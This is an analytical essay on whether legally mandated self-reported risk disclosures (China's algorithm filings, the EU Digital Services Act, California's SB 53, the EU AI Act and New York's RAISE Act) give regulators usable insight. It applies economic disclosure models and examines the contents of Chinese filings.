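# Do mandatory self-reported risk disclosures give AI regulators usable insight?

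## The three disclosure regimes and three tests of usefulness

A self-reported risk disclosure is a legally required document in which a company describes the risks of its own system and what it does about them. Three bodies of law now require them from technology companies. In China, providers of many online services must file their algorithms with the state. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms and search engines must report every year on the harm their services may do to society. California and the EU also require developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to explain how they will keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe.

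All of these laws respond to the same problem. A regulator may want to know whether a video feed pushes self-harm clips to children, or whether a language model could help someone build a weapon. The company has the code, the test results, the user complaints and the engineers who can explain them, while the regulator starts with almost nothing. Officials could investigate each system themselves, but that takes specialist staff and months of work, and the system may have changed by the time they finish. Making the company write down what it knows takes officials far less work, but the company also has the most to lose from candour. Whether officials can learn anything usable from its disclosures depends first on what each law asks for.

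### China's algorithm filings

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Four agencies issued them jointly, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinating. In the English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, "recommendation" is a broad term that covers personalised feeds, rankings and search filters, dispatch systems that assign jobs to workers, and algorithms that generate content.

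Article 24 requires filings from providers of services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". In practice, this loose phrase covers forums, short video, livestreaming and most other places where people publish or spread views. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the service's form, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and the text it proposes to make public. It must also report later changes to this information within ten working days.

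Article 25 gives the authorities 30 working days to issue a filing number and mentions only incomplete materials as a ground for refusal. On paper, therefore, a filing (*beian* in Chinese) is a registration, not a licence, and the service is already running when the authorities receive the documents.

Article 27 separately requires the same group of services to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations". Article 28 also lets the authorities run their own assessments, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. The provider must keep network records and supply technical help and data. Chinese officials can therefore legally examine the system itself, whatever the self-assessment report contains.

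The fines are too small to matter to a large platform, but a suspension of updates would matter to a business that depends on new content. A provider that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or if the circumstances are grave, the authorities suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. Article 33 applies the same range in grave cases to a provider that obtained its filing with false materials or by hiding relevant facts, and the authorities also cancel the filing.

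Two later sets of rules extended the duty. The provisions on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Both use the 2022 rules' criteria for when filing is required, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners explains in *Algorithmic recommendation provisions*. The CAC has since added another filing procedure for generative models offered to the public, in which the authorities test the model before accepting it.

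### The EU's Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Four articles in the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2022 set out a yearly cycle.

Article 34 requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service. Here the term covers a list of societal harms: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to civic debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising, terms of service and data practices affect each risk. It must assess the risks at least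 once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must also keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request.

The article requires an assessment "specific to their services", so a company must write about its own service and not about social media in general. This is a lower bar than precision, because a report can be entirely about one platform and still leave a reader unable to say what the platform has promised.

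Article 35 requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, from redesigning an interface to verifying users' ages, and the company chooses among them.

The third step is an annual independent audit under Article 37, which the company pays for. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion on each legal duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. After anything short of a positive opinion, the company has one month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations or to justify ignoring them.

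Article 42 requires the company to send the risk report, the mitigation measures and the audit papers to the Commission, and to the national authority where it is based, without undue delay after completion. The company must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report.

A company that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The risk assessment required by Article 34 is one of these duties, so a careless assessment is enough to incur a fine, and the Commission has already fined the shopping platform Temu on that ground. The maximum is 1% for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information or refusing an inspection. During an inspection, officials can enter premises, copy records and require explanations of algorithms. The Commission can also order access to databases.

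Until recently this regime covered social networks, marketplaces and conventional search. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a very large search engine. The Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web, and gives January 2027 as OpenAI's deadline to comply. The marketing news site PPC Land, in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), puts the deadline at the end of December, four months after the decision. It also points out that OpenAI itself supplied the user count, the number that brings a company under the disclosure duty.

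It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the risk report will have to cover. The 159.1 million are users of the search function, and many conversations with the chatbot involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, give two arguments for covering more than search. First, Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one. Second, even if it isn't, OpenAI would have to examine the underlying model, because the way it selects, ranks and cites sources shapes what searchers read. The second argument is safer but narrower, since it would leave out the long private conversations that raise most of the worry about users' mental health. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to settle the question through its supervision over the coming months.

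### Frontier developers: from promises to duties

The documents that frontier developers must now write began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that each would publish a safety framework. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level, including by not releasing a model if necessary. No one could enforce the promise. In 2025, California's legislators treated such frameworks as established good practice, but found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

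The result was the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It defines risk much more narrowly than the DSA does. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the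 model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

A large developer has to publish two kinds of document. The first is a frontier safety framework, which sets out its approach to ten matters, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, the role of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer reviews the framework at least yearly and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The second is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, due by the day of release, which summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies usually include this in a longer model report,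 which the statute allows.

The statute sets no minimum quality for a framework. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A large developer must comply with whatever framework it wrote. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaches that framework, fails to publish required disclosures, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

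The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. According to the committee's list of late amendments, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed assessments of internal use from the public documents.

The EU imposes similar duties through its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In this law the phrase means large-scale harm from the most capable models, and is unrelated to the DSA's list. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU Code of Practice of July 2025. A company that signs its safety and security chapter writes a framework and, for each model,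 a model report with test results and the reasons it considers the risk acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

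New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version moved the law close to California's. It adopts the same $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The office can also make rules, according to Wiley's alert. California gave no agency a general power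 to decide what a framework must contain. If New York's office uses its rulemaking power to decide this, it could supply the standards that SB 53 lacks.

### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

Under each of these laws, the disclosure has two versions, or at least two sets of documents, and how much they differ varies by jurisdiction.

It is widest in China. Anyone can look up a filing on the CAC's website, which opened on the day the rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Visitors see the short text that the provider drafted for publication. The self-assessment report stays with the authorities, and Article 29 requires officials to keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn during assessments and inspections.

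In the EU, the public version of a platform's risk report is the regulator's version with passages removed. A company may remove confidential information, or details whose release would weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users, but it must send the Commission the complete text and its reasons for the cuts. The European Commission's *QA audit reports under Digital Services Act* says companies should black out text visibly instead of deleting it, and must justify each cut separately. To claim confidentiality, they must show that few people know the information, that its release would cause serious harm, and that the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's. The Commission may treat an unjustified cut as an infringement in itself.

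The two versions also differ in timing. The first 19 designated services had to complete a risk assessment in August or September 2023, but they had no duty to publish until the first audit, a year later. The Commission encouraged them to release the 2023 reports but could not compel them to. If ChatGPT follows the same calendar, officials will have OpenAI's first assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI may not have to publish a report until the spring of 2028.

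California reverses this arrangement by making the main documents public from the start and giving the state little beyond them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The public cannot obtain either through a records request. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send the full text to anyone, so state officials see the same redacted version as the public, at least until the Attorney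 General starts an investigation.

Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the full framework and model report. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

| | China's filings | DSA | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Services able to sway or mobilise the public | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Developers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations |
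| When | Within 10 working days of launch | Yearly, and before critical new features | Framework reviewed yearly; report by release | Framework kept current; report by release |
| Regulator receives | Self-assessment report and filing form | Full risk and audit reports | Public documents, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Full framework and model report |
| Public sees | Filing number and short description | Redacted reports, months later | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
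| Maximum fine | 100,000 yuan | 6% of turnover | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Nearly all published research relies on the public row of this table, because researchers can't see the other documents. A finding that platforms' published reports are vague is good evidence about what citizens and journalists can learn from them. It is weaker evidence about what the Commission can learn, since the Commission holds the full text and can request supporting documents, and weaker still for the CAC. Judging what the regulator learns from the public reports is much safer in California, where the regulator and the public see nearly the same documents. The non-public versions aren't necessarily better, since a company that says little in public may also have little to tell regulators.

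### Specific, verifiable, decision-relevant

A disclosure can satisfy the law and still be useless to the official who reads it. Three tests help distinguish useful disclosures from useless ones, and they are easier to apply to single statements than to whole documents. The examples below come from an imaginary chatbot company.

A statement is *specific* if it names a measure, threshold, actor or action precisely enough for a reader to tell whether it is true or has been kept. "We apply robust safeguards to protect younger users from inappropriate conversations" fails this test because a reader can't tell which safeguards it refers to, how young the users are or what would count as a lapse. A sentence like this generally fails the other tests too, because it contains nothing to check or act on.

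A statement is *verifiable* if someone other than the company can check it against evidence the company does not control. Suppose a company reports, "In our March tests the model gave usable help with 3 of 4,000 requests for nerve agent instructions." This is precise, and a regulator would care about it. But the company wrote the requests, ran the model, decided what counted as usable help and kept the transcripts, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the figure is accurate.

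A statement is *decision-relevant* if it could change what a regulator does, for example whether it opens a case, blocks a release or orders a fix. "The chatbot launched on 3 March and answers in 24 languages" is specific, and anyone can confirm it online, but it gives a regulator no reason to act. SB 53 requires every transparency report to include the release date and supported languages, which are useful for other purposes but don't help a regulator judge catastrophic risk.

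By contrast, the statement "An account registered to a person under 16 cannot open a romantic role-play chat anywhere in the EU" passes all three tests. A researcher or an official can check it by registering test accounts, without the company's help. If the chats open, the company has reported a safeguard that does not work, and the Commission has grounds for a case under Article 35.

Whether a disclosure passes the last two tests depends partly on who reads it. A journalist cannot verify the nerve agent figure. The Commission could, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model and evaluate it independently. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

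Decision-relevance depends on what the regulator can do. The CAC can cancel a filing, and under the AI Act the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. SB 53 contains no procedure for stopping a release. If a transparency report contains an alarming passage, California's Attorney General can sue over a false statement or a broken framework. But if the report is accurate and the company has followed its own framework, the Attorney General has no grounds to sue, however dangerous the model is.

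## When a company's report on itself is informative

Economists have studied what people reveal when they know more than their readers and can gain from the impression they give. Much of this work dates from the early 1980s and concerns what sellers tell buyers about their products. In the economists' models, how much a reader can learn depends mainly on whether anyone can check the claims and on what happens to a company that stays silent or lies.

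### Claims that others can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller could profit by staying quiet about a poor product. Suppose a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and knows how many are inside. He may be as vague as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer will count them later. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so he states the true number unless the box is empty, in which case the buyer correctly infers that from his silence.

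Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom (1981) derived it in *Good News and Bad News* from a model he called a persuasion game, and one of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. By this logic, an official who reads that a chatbot failed "fewer than 50" of 1,000 safety tests should assume it failed 49. A company whose chatbot failed five would therefore give the exact figure.

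If this always worked, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases where disclosure costs nothing, but he thought such laws were useful when a buyer has "literally no idea of what to ask". A house can have so many defects that making the seller list the known ones is cheaper than going through every possibility. Officials supervising a new kind of AI system often don't know what to ask either.

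Unravelling depends on several conditions, and each of the three regimes breaks some of them.

A company's report on itself is informative only if its claims are easy to check. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can check the boast because "best" is too vague, and unravelling can't begin with a vague statement. Even a specific claim about an AI system takes skilled staff and access to the system to check. The condition partly holds for the European Commission and the Chinese authorities, which can demand that access, but mostly fails for California's officials.

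The reader also has to know that the company has the information. The buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An official who finds nothing about self-harm in a risk report often can't tell whether the company found a problem and left it out or never looked, and a company can exploit this by not running the test. This weakens disclosure in all three regimes, but least under the DSA, because it requires platforms to assess a fixed list of harms and keep the supporting documents.

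Readers can infer bad news from a company's silence only if disclosure wouldn't otherwise harm the company. But details of safeguards and test results can help attackers and competitors. A reader who finds a threshold blacked out can't assume the worst, since a careful company might have blacked it out too. The problem is smaller for the Commission and the CAC, which see fuller documents than the public and California's officials do.

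A company's report on itself is informative only if the reader can take in all of it. Milgrom showed that when a seller has many facts but the buyer can absorb only a few, the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that the rest are no better, but never learns what they are. Broad legal duties to disclose can add to the problem. Grossman pointed out that sellers who fear lawsuits over an omitted fact will disclose so much information, a lot of it irrelevant, that buyers can't judge quality from it.

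Finally, a company has to lose something by staying silent. A buyer can respond to silence by paying less, but a regulator needs legal grounds to act. The Commission has them, because the DSA penalises careless assessments. As written, China's algorithm rules and SB 53 set no minimum quality for disclosures, so a company risks little by submitting a vague but complete document. Of the readers in the three regimes, the Commission most resembles Grossman's buyer, and the public resembles that buyer much less.

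Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to describe but whose failures are easy to see. The seller of such a product can offer a warranty, and buyers treat anything less than a full one as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. A frontier safety framework works a little like a warranty, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer decides what to promise, and no developer could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

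### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk when nobody can check it and the speaker loses nothing by making it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such claims can still carry some information if the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough. Even then, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, never the exact truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

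A simple version shows where the ranges come from. Suppose a system's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The regulator wants its estimate to match the number, while the company wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the regulator's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

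Reporting exact numbers can't work here, because if the regulator believed them, a company whose true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would then report 0.7, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

Now suppose the company may say only "below c" or "above c", where c is some cut-off. On hearing "below c", the regulator's best estimate is the middle of that range, c/2. On hearing "above c", it is (1 + c)/2. Companies on either side of the cut-off will report honestly only if a company exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which message it sends. That company wants an estimate of c + 0.1, so the two available estimates must be equally far from it:

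(c + 0.1) − c/2 = (1 + c)/2 − (c + 0.1)

The solution is c = 0.3, which makes the regulator's two estimates 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A company at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports that it is below the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 would fail because the estimates would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a company at 0.45, which wants 0.55, would falsely report that it is above the cut-off.

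With a bias of 0.1, the company can't credibly send a third message. Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this version of the model in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course: each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. The second range would therefore have to be 0.4 wider than the first, and the third 0.8 wider than the first. These differences alone add up to more than the whole scale. Three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.05, the cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the company can credibly describe its system's safety as low, medium or high. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message is credible.

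With a bias of 0.05, the "high" safety label covers more than half of the scale and "low" covers only about an eighth. The regulator therefore learns most from a "low" label and least from a "high" one, which most companies will use. In the two-message case, the labels still cut the regulator's average squared error by 63% compared with having no report.

The model assumes the company knows exactly how safe its system is. Frontier developers often don't, because the science of measuring catastrophic risk is immature. A company that reports only "medium" may be hiding a precise figure or may not have one, so coarse labels alone are weak evidence of evasion.

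The interests of a company and its regulator can also be too far apart for any label to be informative. Wolitzky gives the example of a sender who wants the same decision whatever the truth is. A company would be in that position if it wanted to avoid an investigation however unsafe its product was, and a regulator should then ignore its unverifiable assurances.

A company's comparison of two of its products may be credible even when its claims about either one alone are not. In an example Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and wants to sell one, but doesn't care which. The buyer can therefore believe the seller's statement about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a platform that expects one inspection, and doesn't care which of its two services is inspected, could credibly tell officials which is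 riskier. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because even a slight preference between the two options could determine what the company says.

Real disclosures fall between the two models. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this middle case, where a sender can lie but faces consequences, such as penalties after random audits. All three regimes penalise some false statements, which should discourage a company from inflating a number. But the company can still leave the number out or write something too vague to be proved false.

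### Admitting a violation

Some disclosures amount to confessions. A developer may have to report that it skipped a test its own framework required, or a platform may have to report that a safeguard never worked. In the model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), a rational offender confesses only if the penalty for confessing (r) is no greater than the penalty for being caught (s) multiplied by the chance of being caught (p), or r ≤ p × s.

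Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught. Under SB 53's $1 million ceiling, its expected penalty for staying silent is at most $100,000, so it will admit the violation only if doing so costs no more than that. If the fine is the full $1 million whether it confesses or is caught, it will keep quiet. To get a confession, the state would have to cut the penalty for a confessed violation by at least $900,000. This discount would have to be larger if detection were less likely.

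The same 10% gives very different expected fines elsewhere. For a platform with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the DSA's maximum fine is €600 million, so the expected fine for silence could reach €60 million. China's maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, which makes the expected fine 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, although the threat of suspended updates adds to the deterrent.

A company deciding whether to report a violation has more than fines to consider. Admitting the violation can delay a launch or attract lawsuits, and being caught hiding it can hurt the company far more through lost trust than SB 53's penalty would. These effects belong on both sides of the inequality, and for a well-known developer they may outweigh the fine. Nobody has good estimates of them, so the $100,000 is a measure of how weak the legal incentive is, but we can't use it to predict what a developer will do.

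Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people fail to report. The reduction in punishment for confessing may be too small. Some offenders underestimate the risk of punishment or don't know that they have broken a rule, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated. Others have good reason to think that nobody will find out. SB 53 makes the last two more likely, because the developer writes the rules it must follow and can make them vague. If its framework promises "appropriate" testing, neither the developer nor the Attorney General can easily tell when the developer has broken that promise.

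Confession also can't replace inspection. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authorities save money because they don't have to investigate those who confess, but they must keep investigating some of those who don't. If they stop, the probability of being caught falls to zero and violators have no reason to confess.

California's law is weaker than the DSA but may encourage more candour, because a developer can accurately report an alarming capability without admitting a violation. Under the DSA, a platform that reports a serious, unaddressed harm gives the Commission evidence for a case against it.

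### Making the company plan

A report that tells officials little could still be worth requiring if writing it makes the company safer. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain that a regulator can specify the technology a firm uses, set limits on the harm it causes, or require it to plan how to control its own risks. They call the third approach management-based regulation and argue that it suits industries in which firms differ widely and regulators struggle to measure results. Both conditions hold for large platforms and frontier AI.

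American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production and the points where they could control them. At each point the firm sets a limit, monitors whether it stays within that limit, records the results and says what it will do if it exceeds the limit. Chemical plants received similar rules in 1992, after a 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

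Frontier safety frameworks are much like food safety plans, with capability thresholds in place of limits on contamination. But food inspectors can also read the firm's records, take samples and make their own measurements, so what they know about the meat doesn't depend on how candid the firm is in its plan.

Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure rules as "elementary forms of management-based regulation" when the rules are meant to make managers more aware of the harm their firms cause. A company has to gather some information about its risks before it can describe them, and it has to choose a threshold before it can write one down. The people who do this work know the system better than any official does.

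A firm can produce a plan without doing the planning, because lawyers or consultants can cover every required heading while the engineers carry on as before. Regulators find this hard to prevent, partly because it is unclear what counts as good management, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. The evidence was also thin for a long time. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) found relatively few empirical studies. The argument for planning is plausible, but a polished document does little to support it. A delayed launch or a changed product that the company can trace to its assessment would be better evidence.

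### What the models predict

If unravelling occurs, we would expect companies with good results to publish exact figures wherever outsiders can check them, and vagueness to be a sign of bad results. Where readers are short of time or can't tell what a company has left out, we would expect long, favourable reports that omit the worst findings.

The cheap talk model implies that when nobody can check companies' claims, those claims will be limited to a few broad labels, and most companies will choose the favourable one. The model would not easily explain precise figures that nobody can check, unless the company expects a penalty for lying or shares the regulator's aims.

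Kaplow and Shavell's account implies that companies will rarely admit to breaking their own rules, especially in California, and that most admissions will concern matters that journalists, researchers or former staff have already exposed or could soon expose.

If mandatory planning works, we would expect companies to change their products or testing after an assessment, even when the published report is uninformative. We would expect the same text to reappear each year, even as the systems it describes change, if paperwork has replaced planning.

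## What China's algorithm filings tell the public and the regulator

China's filing system is the oldest of the three regimes. Companies write a short public description that contains almost nothing about risk. They also give officials forms and documents that cover risk under several headings, but outsiders can't read these.

### What a company files

A company must itself pass a check before it can submit an algorithm, according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration*. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), drawing on the official forms and manuals, lists the documents required for this check as the company's business licence, its website or app licence, and identity documents for its legal representative and the person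 responsible for the algorithm. The company also signs a letter of commitment and describes how it organises its security work. Naming a responsible person matters because individuals can face criminal charges in extreme cases.

The company then describes the product and the algorithm. For the product, it states how users reach each function that relies on the algorithm, how many people use the product each month, whether they can control personalisation and how the company protects minors.

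The newsletter Pekingnology went through the algorithm forms screen by screen in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, using the system's 2022 user manual. The company described its algorithm in at most 200 Chinese characters, about a short paragraph. It also chose the type of input data from a menu and answered yes or no to whether the inputs included biometric or identity information. Naming the training datasets was optional.

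Sheehan and Du (2022) read the same manual for *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* and treated dataset names and sources as required. If Pekingnology is right that companies could leave the section blank, officials may have no list of datasets for some algorithms. News reports at the time suggested that companies might also be handing over their code, but Sheehan and Du found no sign of this.

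The main document on risk is the self-assessment report, which the company writes on a CAC template. The 2022 rules name five types of algorithm, but the CAC has seven templates because it separates search from content filtering, and generative AI services for the public from generative technology supplied to other businesses. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that both these suppliers and the services that use their technology must file.

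All seven templates cover risk mitigation and the protection of users' rights. The other headings depend on the type of algorithm, as Pi and colleagues found:

| Type of algorithm | Further headings in the self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Governance of content, diversity of content |
| Search | Governance of content, diversity of content |
| Ranking and selection | Governance of content, diversity of content |
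| Content filtering | Governance of content |
| Dispatch and scheduling | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI for the public | Governance of content, model security, data security |
| Generative AI supplied to businesses | Model security, data security |

A video app therefore has to address whether its feed is too narrow, and a delivery company has to evaluate the decisions its dispatch system makes. These are sensible questions, but we can't tell from the headings alone how precisely companies answer them.

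### What the public can read

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du found them "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". Their example was "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social network Weibo. According to the filing, Weibo scores each topic like this:

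(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula. The formula also doesn't show why one topic ranks above another. Suppose one topic scores 50, 30 and 20 for the three kinds of popularity, and a second scores 30, 20 and 10. With the same coefficient, the first topic ranks higher, by 100 to 60. If the second topic's coefficient is twice as high, the second ranks higher, by 120 to 100. A reader who doesn't know how Weibo sets the coefficient can't check a ranking or tell whether the company has favoured a topic.

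Accounts of what the public can see differ because there are two public documents. Sheehan and Du describe explanations of how each algorithm works, while Pi and colleagues list only the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number.

The public can see two documents about a filed algorithm. The first is the list that the CAC issues with each batch of filings, which contains the six items that Pi and colleagues describe. In a copy of the August 2022 list, the stated use of the search engine 360's algorithm is to find web pages that meet the user's needs, based on the words the user types in. The second is the company's own text, which, according to the Guangzhou guide, covers the algorithm's basic principle, operating mechanism, application scenarios and purpose. The guide gives the same four headings for every type of algorithm, and none of them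 is about risk, so a company could complete this text without mentioning any way its algorithm might cause harm.

Many companies also post these texts on their own websites. Aliyun Drive, Alibaba's cloud storage service, has posted a complete entry for its content filter. It writes that the filter scans the text, images, audio and video that users upload, store or share, looking for pornography, gambling, fraud, "feudal superstition" and other banned material. The filter sorts what it finds by confidence level, and each level is handled differently. A user can learn from this that the company scans files they have only stored, but not what the confidence levels are, what happens at each one or how often the filter flags innocent files.

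Other entries contain stock phrases. The video platform Youku promises in its notice on recommendation algorithms to diversify search results to "avoid excessive concentration of the same type of content". The map app Amap uses the same Chinese phrase in its explanation of how its algorithms recommend places. Alibaba owns both companies, so this may show only that they share a legal department. Still, readers can't learn much about either system from a phrase that is used for both videos and restaurants.

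The notice on algorithms and models from Quark, another Alibaba company, covers a generative system that answers health questions. Quark says the system works out what the user means, generates an answer and filters the text for safety, and that it retrieves evidence to make the answers more accurate. Quark's statement of the basic principle doesn't include an error rate, the first thing a doctor or health official would ask for.

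Some public texts are more informative. In 2022 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, wrote that its recommendations always include a random item and some content from categories the user rarely watches. Researchers could test this by setting up accounts and watching only one kind of video on them. Douyin didn't say how much unfamiliar content it includes, so even a very small amount would fit this description. Still, the example shows that a company can describe a safeguard in enough detail for outsiders to check it without revealing its code.

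The filings have also been hard to search. Pi and colleagues found no searchable website and had to download the CAC's lists as Word documents and combine them. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the algorithm filing system with a single system that also covers generative AI and blockchain services. One aim is to make it easier for the public to look up filings, according to the CAC's notice on the launch of the new filing system (2026). People can search by organisation, filing name or number, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying IT Home's report on the launch (2026). But the entries will be no more informative unless the CAC also changes what companies must publish.

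### The filings as a census

The public lists are much better at showing which companies offer which services. Han Kun counted 223 filed algorithms in January 2023. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative technology supplied to other businesses made up another 20%. Tencent had the most entries (33), followed by ByteDance (23) and Baidu (19). But 76% of the organisations had only one entry, and the five largest filers accounted for less than 2% of all entries.

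These figures, which come from the lists as a whole rather than any single entry, show how quickly generative AI spread through Chinese business and how many small firms took part. A regulator planning new chatbot rules would want to know that it will have to deal with thousands of companies, most of them small.

DeepSeek first appeared in the register in the batch of June 2024, seven months before its language model made it famous around the world. Readers could have learned that it had an algorithm on file, but nothing in the public fields distinguished it from the other small companies. It still had only two entries in November 2025, so the number of filings is a poor guide to a company's importance. Officials can judge that importance better than the public because they also receive the number of monthly users.

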